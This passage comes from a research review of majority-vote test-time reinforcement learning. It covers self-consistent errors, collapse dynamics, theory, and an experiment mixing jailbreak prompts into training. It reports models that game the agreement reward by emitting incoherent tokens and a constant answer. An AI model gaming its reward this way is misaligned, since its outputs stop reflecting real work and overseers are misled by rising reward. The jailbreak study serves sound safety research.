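In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They found that such errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger.

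Althoubi drew fifteen samples per question and counted an error as self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the greedy answer. One of the detectors tested was semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.882 when the samples disagreed but only 0.461 for self-consistent errors, slightly worse than chance.

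A score near or below chance follows almost directly from the definition. When all the samples agree on a wrong answer, the measured spread is as low as it can be, so a correct answer can never look more certain. The finding about model size is more informative because it suggests that using larger models won't be enough to remove the problem. Tan and colleagues also found clear weaknesses in all four detection methods they tested, including methods that do not rely on agreement, and they propose a probe that draws on a second model.

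Newer models repeat errors too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, then sampled three more answers to each question from each model. After correcting marking errors and dropping one disputed question, they counted nine wrong answers from DeepSeek and eight from Sonnet. All three extra samples repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's wrong answers and two of Sonnet's.

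Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. Asking for a confidence score along with the answer gave 0.956 and 0.937. The comparison puts agreement at some disadvantage, since three extra samples allow only four possible scores, and there were very few errors to detect. But more samples might not fix the problem of repeated mistakes.

### Hard science questions

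GPQA-Diamond is a hard test for voting because its wrong options are designed to be plausible. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples from each of two small models on each of the benchmark's 198 questions, then compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

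Both can be true because the losses and gains differ in size. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question that a model gets right 10% of the time, but it can raise accuracy by as much as 55 points on a question that the model gets right 45% of the time. Bahuguna counts a loss of any size, so 56.6% measures how common losses are and is a poor measure of how large they are.

Bahuguna then grouped the questions by the share of samples behind the majority answer:

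| Share behind majority answer | Qwen: questions | Qwen: majority right | Llama: questions | Llama: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

For Qwen, high agreement was a useful sign of correctness, but the majority answer was still wrong almost half the time. For Llama, agreement showed no clear relationship with correctness. Bahuguna stresses that Llama did worse in its highest-agreement group than in its lowest, but the difference is less than one question out of 35. Llama also scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little knowledge for its agreement to reflect.

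Agreement was more useful for saving computation. Bahuguna tested a rule that stopped after eight samples if at least three quarters of them agreed and otherwise took a 64-sample vote. Compared with always taking the 64-sample vote, the rule used about a third fewer samples, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points.

Token probabilities did not help to settle disagreements between samples for the same question. In a further experiment with Qwen, Bahuguna measured how much more probable each sample's chosen letter was than the next-best letter. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority, its chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times as probable as the next-best. Across the whole benchmark, correct samples were slightly more likely to have a large margin, but among samples for the same question, the margin did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers. A signal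 can therefore help to rank questions by difficulty without helping to choose between answers to the same question.

Bahuguna does not explain why agreement failed to indicate correctness. Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates errors, but that can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. The plausible wrong options probably matter more here, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may choose the same wrong option every time.

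Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar pattern in a larger data set of 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, taken 50 at a time for each question. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59, and it was higher on AIME than on GPQA for every model.

The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the highest agreement between samples on GPQA, but its agreement was the least informative about correctness. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those, compared with 52% of all cases.

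The 48% figure is a rough estimate. The samples came from 53 students on a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or dates. Ding later compared recorded versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on 48 questions. Samples from the larger model again agreed with each other more at the same accuracy, but the gap in correlation was too small to distinguish from chance.

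The GPT-4.1 prompts also lacked a request for step-by-step reasoning. When the students added one for GPT-4.1-mini, the error rate at high agreement fell from 39% to 28%. The 48% figure is therefore a poor estimate for models that reason before answering.

Stronger models still make confident mistakes, though these make up a smaller share of their answers. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who reworded financial questions without changing their meaning. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten of the questions correctly, but in 60% of the errors, they gave consistent answers across at least 80% of the versions.

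Different models can share these mistakes. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of 46 GPQA questions wrong, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option. Given how often each model chose each letter, chance would produce about five matches. So a vote across models provides less independent evidence than the number of models suggests.

Voting can still help on factual questions. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang, in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, found that voting improved results on both reasoning and knowledge-recall questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Whether voting helps seems to depend less on the subject matter than on whether the model's most probable answer is usually right.

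### Option order and guessing

In multiple-choice tests, samples can also agree because the model tends to pick a particular letter. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, running each with its answer options in the original order and in two random orders. The accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions.

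Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever its content. This bias against D doesn't by itself explain the drop in accuracy, because the correct answers were evenly divided among the four letters in the original order, and random shuffling should leave them roughly even. For the smaller model, the confidence intervals for accuracy also overlap (35% to 65% before shuffling, 19% to 41% after). The unstable answers are therefore better evidence of an order effect than the drop in accuracy.

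The order of the options probably does not explain Althoubi's result, since both modes used the same weights and received the same options. The control is not perfect, though, because reasoning could still change how strongly the order influences an answer.

Guessing sets a separate limit on how well agreement can work. Althoubi considers a model that knows the answers to a fraction K of the questions and guesses the rest at random. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, then

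$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{highest possible AUROC} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

The first term covers correct answers that the model knew, which a perfect signal could rank above every wrong answer. The second covers lucky guesses, which no signal from inside the model can separate from unlucky ones. Google's Gemma-3-12B was 38.6% accurate on GPQA, so on this account it knew about 18% of the answers and guessed more than half of those it got right. A signal from inside the model could therefore have reached an AUROC of at most 0.735, and agreement reached 0.605. Comparing that score with one from open-ended mathematics would understate how well agreement works on GPQA.

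Models also tend to rely too heavily on text in certain positions in long documents. Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, found that voting made results worse on long-context tasks. If the model misses the same passage in every sample, voting can't recover the missing information.

### Long answers

Voting on long responses requires a rule for deciding when two responses agree. For example, two pieces of medical advice may recommend the same treatment but differ on when it is dangerous. Oh and Lee note in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* that existing methods that extend voting to long responses lose accuracy on short-answer tests.

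*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted TTRL to long responses in two ways. In response voting, a frozen copy of the model reduces each response to its main recommendation, a program groups the recommendations by shared words, and responses in the largest group get the reward. In claim consensus, the frozen copy splits the responses into separate claims. A claim is accepted if at least half the responses support it, and each response's reward is the share of accepted claims it covers.

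Their own method, SERPO, does not use frequency as the reward. It works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the original model writes grading criteria for each question.
2. Another frozen copy judges whether each response meets each criterion, and the probability it gives to "pass" becomes the score.
3. The program stores examples of good, middling and bad responses according to these scores.
4. It periodically adds new criteria based on the stored examples, and it removes criteria that repeatedly fail to separate good responses from bad ones.
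5. GRPO trains the model on the combined scores.

The table compares the three methods on HealthBench (medical conversations) and ResearchQA (scholarly questions). GPT-5.1 graded the final responses using the benchmarks' official criteria, which the models did not have access to during training.

| Model and benchmark | Before | Response voting | Claim consensus | SERPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 32.30 | 34.27 | 43.71 | 49.83 |
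| Qwen3-4B, ResearchQA | 57.29 | 57.91 | 69.39 | 77.60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, HealthBench | 44.68 | 53.75 | 60.88 | 65.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ResearchQA | 68.62 | 67.43 | 79.45 | 83.18 |

Response voting added almost nothing in three of the four cases, but it gained nine points for Qwen3.5-9B on HealthBench. Claim consensus did much better than response voting in every case, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from comparing whole responses than from relying on agreement.

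Claim consensus still gives a response no credit for including a warning that most other responses leave out, because the warning never becomes an accepted claim. The formula also has no penalty for extra claims, so a longer response can score higher by including more of them. The gains did not always transfer to other benchmarks. After training on HealthBench, Qwen3-4B's score on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, fell by 3.9 points with claim consensus and rose by 2.7 with SERPO.

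SERPO's advantage depends on the model's own verdicts, which can miss the same mistakes the model makes. Those verdicts helped on these two benchmarks, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria and judgements may inherit the original model's biases.

### Questions with several right answers

Some questions have more than one correct answer, so samples can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, several causal explanations may fit the same set of observations. TTRL rewards only the most frequent answer, so it trains the model away from valid alternatives.

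Using frequency to estimate correctness favours common answers, while preserving variety requires giving rare ones extra weight. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this the "Frequency Conflict" in *MS-TTRL*. Frequency alone can't show whether a rare answer is a valid alternative or a mistake.

The metric was the share of valid solutions that a trained model could find, averaged over problems. On a task of reconstructing three-dimensional structures, TTRL left both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B at 9.07%, with no variation over five training runs. On a causal discovery task, both models scored 36.94%. Identical scores would be expected if each trained model had settled on a single valid solution per problem, since the score would then depend only on how many solutions each problem has. In several of the three-dimensional settings, TTRL's accuracy was close to perfect, so a test that accepted any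 valid answer would not have shown the loss of other valid solutions.

MS-TTRL, their alternative, separates the two uses of frequency. The model checks each distinct solution several times by reasoning backwards from it to the conditions in the problem. Solutions that pass most checks count as correct, those that fail most get zero reward, and uncertain ones get a reward equal to their pass rate until the model checks them again. For a solution that counts as correct, the reward is

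$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{G}{n},$$

where G is the number of samples, n is the number that gave this solution, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Rare solutions therefore earn more, but only after they have passed the model's checks.

With this reward, Qwen3-8B found 57.1% of the valid solutions on the three-dimensional task and 61.7% on the causal one. A comparison method trained with true labels found 54.5% and 65.2%. These tasks have explicit rules that a proposed solution must satisfy, which probably makes checking easier than for most questions.

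On MACE-Math, a benchmark of mathematics problems with multiple solutions, Qwen3-1.7B found 34.4% of the solutions after TTRL and 44.3% after MS-TTRL, compared with 68.2% after training on true labels. Both the TTRL and MS-TTRL results were below that of the untrained model.

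## How repeated training makes a model certain, right or wrong

Each TTRL update makes the current majority answer a little more likely, and so more likely to win the next vote. In what He et al. call sharpening, training moves probability towards the answer the model already prefers, whether right or wrong. They worked out how sharpening should proceed on a single question, then looked at what happens when a model trains on thousands.

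### What one full update does

The derivation starts from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which asks for a high average reward without moving too far from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to question x, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart the two distributions are, and β sets the penalty for moving away. If the reward stays fixed, this problem has an exact solution:

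$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

With the majority reward of 1 or 0, the solution multiplies the probability of every majority response by e^(1/β) before rescaling and leaves the others alone. If the majority answer has total probability p before the update and p* after it, then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

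A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). He et al. then use the updated model as the reference for the next round, which multiplies the odds by the same factor again.

The table shows an example with β = 1, which makes the factor about 2.72. The majority answer, which is wrong, starts at 0.40, and the true answer starts at 0.25.

| Full updates | Odds of majority answer | Its probability | Probability of true answer | Probability outside the majority answer, relative to the row above |
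|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.25 | – |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

This result depends on resetting the reference each round. If the penalty always measured distance from the original model, the optimum in this example would stay at 0.64 however long training went on. In practice the penalty is usually far too weak to hold the probability that low. When He and colleagues tested one, they set β to 0.005, which makes the factor e^200, so even with a fixed reference the majority answer would take nearly all the probability. That penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, and their default runs had no KL penalty.

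### The convergence theorem and its stated rate

A theorem by He and colleagues covers training in which the model votes again after every update. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises with each update. Under these assumptions, the probability converges to 1 geometrically, with the gap shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update. In the limit, the model always gives its first majority answer, and the lines of reasoning that lead to it keep their original relative frequencies.

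These assumptions are too weak for the conclusion. A probability that always rises need not approach 1, since it could climb from 0.40 towards 0.50 in ever smaller steps. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, which is that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update's optimum. That is enough for convergence, but not at the stated rate. If each update covers a fraction η of the distance, the remainder eventually shrinks per update by a factor of

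$$1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta}).$$

This equals e^(−1/β) only when η = 1, which is a full update, and real training makes partial updates. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.94 instead of 0.37, so about 15 partial updates have the same effect as one full update. The appendix limits the faster rate to the ideal case of full updates, but the theorem in the main text omits this condition.

The proof also reverses an inequality. It uses the factor above as the most that can remain after a late update, when it is the least. The last column of the table shows this for full updates, where the ratio falls from 0.59 towards 0.37 without going below it. The error doesn't affect the main conclusion, because the ratio does not approach 1 and the remainder still falls to zero.

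He and colleagues checked the prediction on four MATH-500 problems, training on each one separately for 50 steps with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the samples and rose to 80% to 91% after 20 steps and at least 98.5% after 50. None lost its lead during training. Over the last 30 steps, the share of other answers shrank by an average of 8% to 12% per step, which looks like the gradual rate of partial updates. With 1,024 samples, though, the vote is unlikely to flip by chance. The main training runs used eight samples per vote, so the first assumption is much less safe there.

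*JURY-RL* (2026) points out that as agreement grows under GRPO, the advantage of each majority sample shrinks towards zero while the penalty on each dissenter grows without limit, although the penalty does have a limit for any fixed group size. In a group of 32 with one dissenter, the 31 others get an advantage of +0.18 each and the dissenter gets −5.6. A rare correct answer is therefore penalized most heavily just before it disappears.

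### Training on one question at a time

To see whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces preferences, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes with eight samples per pass. They then tracked whether the model's greedy answer to that problem was right.

The greedy answer changed between right and wrong in only three of the 25 runs, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two runs that improved, that sample was mostly correct even though the greedy answer began wrong. In the run that got worse, the highest-reward sample kept switching between right and wrong.

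These runs rewarded the mean log-probability of a response's tokens, not agreement with a majority vote, so they are direct evidence about confidence rewards but only indirect evidence about TTRL. They also provide little evidence about questions outside the training set. On such questions, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that 20 steps of majority-vote training corrected 13 of 66 wrong majority answers and made 3 of 68 right ones wrong.

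### Rise and fall on a large training set

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems. One run used majority votes and another used the true answers. They tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with 32 samples per question.

Early in training, the majority-vote run matched and sometimes outperformed the true-label run. Later it collapsed, meaning that the majority reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

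They then varied the settings to see whether better tuning would prevent it:

- With 32 samples per question, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it did so within 220. With eight or fewer it stayed stable for a full pass over the data, which takes about 270 steps.
- Splitting each batch of 64 questions into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps. The later updates in a batch used samples and votes from a model that had already changed.
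- Sampling at temperatures of 0.6 or 0.8 made label accuracy unstable. A temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak.

Taking more samples only makes the vote a better estimate of the answer the model already gives most often, so training makes the model certain of that answer sooner. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes over the data.

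They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that its timing depends on the model "rather than engineering choices". The evidence for both claims is mixed. Changing the settings had a large effect, delaying the collapse from step 20 to step 1,000. The model clearly matters too. In further runs on the same data, the reward accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B had collapsed by step 40 and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. The reward accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already trained extensively on worked reasoning, stayed above 0.8 throughout, though it might have collapsed in a longer run.

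The theorem does not explain this fall. If the model settled on its first majority answer to each question, its accuracy on the training questions would end at its initial label accuracy. That is usually higher than the accuracy of a single sample, so accuracy would rise and then level off. Reward accuracy can drop to nearly zero only if the model stops giving the right answer even on questions where that had been the majority answer, so errors must be spreading from one question to another.

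### The same answer to every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, looked at what a collapsed model writes. Their method, self-rewarded training, uses the same majority reward as TTRL but mainly on ordinary training sets. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 questions per step and 32 samples per question, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. The outcome depended on the training set:

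| Training set | Questions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | Matched training on true labels |
| MATH | 12,000 | Matched training on true labels, then collapsed after more than two passes |
| DAPO | 17,398 | Peaked at 400 to 600 steps with about 75% of the final accuracy from true labels, then collapsed |

At its peak, each run had roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy. When the DAPO run collapsed, the majority reward jumped and the model's KL divergence from the original rose sharply. By step 1,200 the model was answering every question with a string of incoherent tokens followed by the final answer 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

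The DAPO run used 16 questions per step, so it had seen fewer than 10,000 of its 17,398 questions when it peaked. The decline began before the model had gone through the data once, so repeated practice on the same questions can't have caused it.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, in separate experiments on 7,500 MATH problems. Accuracy rose early and then dropped sharply. As it dropped, the number of different final answers in each batch fell until the model gave the same answer across whole batches.

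Shafayat and colleagues attribute the collapse to the objective. The reward depends only on agreement, so a model that gives an identical response to every question earns the maximum. But a model also earns the maximum if it gives a different fixed answer to each question, or if it answers every question correctly. The reward alone therefore doesn't explain why training ends in collapse rather than in the outcome of He and colleagues' theorem, where each question keeps its own first majority answer. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems a constant answer is easier to learn than a solution.

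Ye and colleagues attribute the collapse to updates on the answer tokens. The vote rewards a final answer, and the update raises the probability of writing that answer directly, so the model can get more reward without reasoning better. Their method blocks updates on the answer tokens, and its training runs did not collapse. However, it also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a graded reward, so the stable runs don't establish that blocking those updates prevented the collapse.

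Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they located with a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small sample was enough.
- They took the pseudo-labels from the original model and never updated them. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- They trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. Ranking questions by how many samples backed the majority answer worked about as well as ranking them by true accuracy, and it needs no labels. The model did not collapse in three passes, though Shafayat and colleagues note that longer training might still have caused it.

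The second finding seems to conflict with an experiment by He and colleagues, who also fixed the labels. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 questions only once, then made 1,024 updates using rewards from the majority votes on those responses. The majority reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. The results probably differ because Shafayat and colleagues fixed only the labels and kept sampling new responses, while He and colleagues also reused the old responses. Fixed labels therefore don't prevent this collapse when the training responses are out of date.

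### Why small sets stay stable

He and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k. Each run lasted exactly 600 steps, with 32 questions per step, so the model saw each question far more often when the subset was small.

| Questions in set | Times the model saw each question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
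| 512 | 38 | Collapsed |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapsed |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapsed |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapsed |

They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. The runs on 32 questions never collapsed and the runs on 512 always did.

Test-time training, which usually uses small datasets, was also stable. He et al. trained the same model on the 40 questions of AMC 2023. Majority reward and true accuracy both rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. Shafayat et al. saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024.

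"Stable" here means that accuracy settled at some level, not that training corrected the model's errors. By the end of the AIME run, the model gave a single response to nearly every question, so it was as certain as the collapsed model. He and colleagues also trained on 32 questions chosen because the majority vote was wrong. After 100 steps every pseudo-label was still wrong, but the run was also stable by their standard because accuracy on other benchmarks did not fall, and in fact rose.

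The two groups explain the stability differently. He and colleagues propose that a model can memorise answers to a few questions through small, local changes, while a large set forces changes that affect everything it does. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 questions and about twice that on 512. That difference is fairly small given how different the outcomes were, and it could as easily be a result of collapse as a cause. Shafayat and colleagues point out that training effectively stops once every vote is unanimous, which happens quickly on a small set because there are fewer questions on which the model is still undecided.

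Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this second idea into a mathematical model. Each of N questions has two possible answers, and a score z_i measures how strongly the model leans towards one of them on question i. Part of the score is specific to the question. The rest comes from a parameter that all questions share, such as a general tendency to write a particular number. On average, training changes the score at the rate

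$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where η is now the learning rate, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, F is the push that the vote gives to a single question, and ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all questions.

The first term is ordinary sharpening, and it gets weaker as N grows because each question receives a smaller share of the training. The second term doesn't weaken, because the updates from every question add up in the shared parameter. If these updates push towards different answers, they cancel at first, but any small imbalance grows for as long as the model is undecided on most questions. With three samples per vote, undecided means that the model gives its most likely answer less than about 79% of the time. In a small set, the model settles on a separate answer to each question before the imbalance matters, whereas in a large set the imbalance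 has time to grow until the model gives the same answer to every question.

In Ding's simulations this produced a sharp threshold. For one value of λ and a model that initially gave its preferred answer 62% of the time, collapse began at about 536 questions. Ding chose λ rather than measuring it in a language model, so the closeness to He and colleagues' 512 is a coincidence. Models that started above 79% never collapsed at any size.

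That last result is consistent with training on the easiest third of DAPO, which has about 5,800 questions. The model did not collapse there, though it should have if only the number of questions mattered. Ding's account also explains how a model can collapse before it has seen every training question once, because its answers to unseen questions also depend on the shared parameter.

The evidence from real networks is more limited. Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to say whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network never collapsed when it was built without a shared pathway that could push all answers the same way, but it did collapse once Ding added such a pathway back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. However, the predictions of which runs would collapse were right in only 71%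 of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time, and one confident network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Nobody has measured the shared pathway in a language model that collapsed, so Ding's account is the most complete explanation available but is not established.

A small test set reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't eliminate it. In the experiments with multiple-choice AMC problems described earlier, TTRL collapsed when each question had four options. Ye and colleagues also report that their method prevented a collapse in test-time training. The type of answer and the model's initial confidence also seem to affect this risk.

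### Harmful requests among the test questions

If training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, it should also strengthen unwanted behaviour. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues tested this in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran TTRL on AMC mathematics questions mixed with jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They used six jailbreaks for every ten mathematics questions. The table shows the percentage of held-out jailbreak prompts that drew a harmful response before and after training, as judged by a separate safety model. Each column is a different collection of jailbreaks.

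| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies the model's dominant behaviour, making safe models safer and unsafe ones more harmful. The claim about safe models has good support. Models that mostly refused at the start nearly always refused more often afterwards, whereas TTRL on mathematics alone left refusal rates almost unchanged in most cases. The claim about unsafe models rests on a single result. Three of the 15 combinations began with mostly harmful responses, and only one of them became more harmful. In another, the rate of harmful responses fell from 74% to zero.

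Khattar and colleagues attribute the difference to the program taking the last token of each response as its "answer". Refusals tend to end in fewer ways than harmful responses, so they can win the vote even when they are a minority. If they are right, TTRL strengthens the most common extracted answer, which may not be the most common behaviour. Khattar and colleagues tried another extraction rule, but the results were inconsistent across models and jailbreaks.

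The added prompts also reduced what the models learned from the mathematics questions. In all 15 combinations, AMC accuracy ended 1.5 to 14 points lower than after ordinary TTRL, even though Khattar and colleagues trained for longer to keep the number of mathematics questions the same. In eight of the nine Llama runs, accuracy ended below the untrained model's. The training logs look like the start of the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues described. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, often wrote that a question was "a classic problem" and that the answer was 0. This happened even though the mixed sets held only about 130 prompts.

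When Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary instructions instead of the jailbreaks, the rate of harmful responses on JailbreakV-28k still rose for all five models, by between 2 and 16 points. They suggest that training rewarded the models for following instructions and so made them more compliant in general. That may be right, but the reward only checked whether responses ended the same way, not whether they followed the instruction. The smaller increases may also be noise, since the paper gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy after ordinary TTRL as 14.0% in one place and 11.0% in another. The larger increases, such as Llama-3.2-3B's rise from 4% to 20%, are harder to dismiss, and someone who watched only the majority reward would have missed them.

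## Why training on wrong votes can still help

TTRL can make a model more accurate than its first majority vote, which would be impossible if training only made the model settle on its first majority answers, as in the sharpening theorem. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang) points out that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority accuracy on MATH-500, measured over 64 samples, from 66.4% to 85.2%. The majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on many questions, even though training had been rewarding a wrong answer on them.

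The same thing happened in their held-out test from the previous section, where about 20% of the wrong majority answers became right after training. When they split one model's samples into two halves and took a majority vote in each, only about 7% of the wrong majority answers in one half were right in the other, so chance explains at most part of the change.

### A training set with almost no correct votes

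In the run mentioned in the previous section, He and colleagues trained on 32 questions with wrong majorities, and accuracy still rose on two other benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. To find such questions, they drew 64 samples from Qwen3-1.7B-Base for each question in DAPO-17k and kept those where more than 40% of the samples gave the same wrong answer. During training, each vote used only eight samples, so the right answer could occasionally win, but it did so only at a few early steps, on one or two questions.

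In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on six MATH-500 questions, one at a time, with a confidence reward that mostly favoured wrong samples. Two other questions went from wrong to right, but the same two had also done so when they trained on them directly. The model was probably close to answering them correctly, so almost any training that made it more decisive might have been enough.

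Their explanation is that training on one question also sharpens the model on others, making it more likely to give its preferred answer, which helps wherever that answer is right. This could account for the gains in single-sample accuracy on AIME and AMC, but it doesn't explain how majority accuracy can rise. The experiment also lacked a comparison run with random or format-only rewards, so we can't tell how much the wrong votes contributed.

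### One update over many questions

Wilson and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to look at one question at a time. For each question, GRPO computes a gradient, which is the change to the weights that would make the rewarded samples more likely. It then adds up the gradients for a batch and changes the weights once. Vote-based and true-label rewards are identical except on questions where the majority is wrong, so only those questions make the two updates differ.

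In two Qwen3 models trained on batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in the model's output on that question. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a batch of 64, it caused 0.83%. Nearly all the rest came from the other questions, because every question's gradient changes the same weights.

These percentages understate the share because the measure grows with the square of the step. A step ten times as long changed the output about a hundred times as much. On a linear scale, the question's own gradient supplies roughly 3% to 9% of the movement. This share is still small, but it rises quickly as batches get smaller. With eight questions, the published share was 3% to 10% for the Qwen models and 30% for the Llama model.

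A wrong label therefore has little effect on how the model's answers to that question change. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the analysed questions. The vote-based update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those, according to a first-order estimate.

### Why scattered errors cancel

Wilson and colleagues split the vote-based update into two parts:

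$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\kappa)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp.$$

G_true is the update that true labels would have produced. The shrinkage, κ, is the fraction of it that voting fails to deliver. E_⊥ is the misdirection, the part of the vote-based update at right angles to G_true. Shrinkage does little harm, since it acts like a lower learning rate, but misdirection turns the update. The size of the misdirection relative to the true-label update, R_⊥, is given by

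$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of those questions whose majority vote is wrong. s_e is the typical length of one question's error, and s_g is the typical length of one question's true-label gradient. The error coherence, ρ_e, is the average alignment between the errors of two different questions. It is 0 if the errors point in unrelated directions and 1 if they point the same way. ρ_g is the same quantity for the true-label gradients.

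If the errors are unrelated, they add up like the steps of a random walk, so the length of their sum grows with the square root of B. The true-label gradients partly agree, so in a large batch the length of their sum grows in proportion to B and eventually dwarfs the errors. If the errors agree too, both sums grow at the same rate, and R_⊥ approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}.$$

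The table applies the formula to a batch in which 40% of the majority votes are wrong, ρ_g is 0.02, and errors and true-label gradients have the same length.

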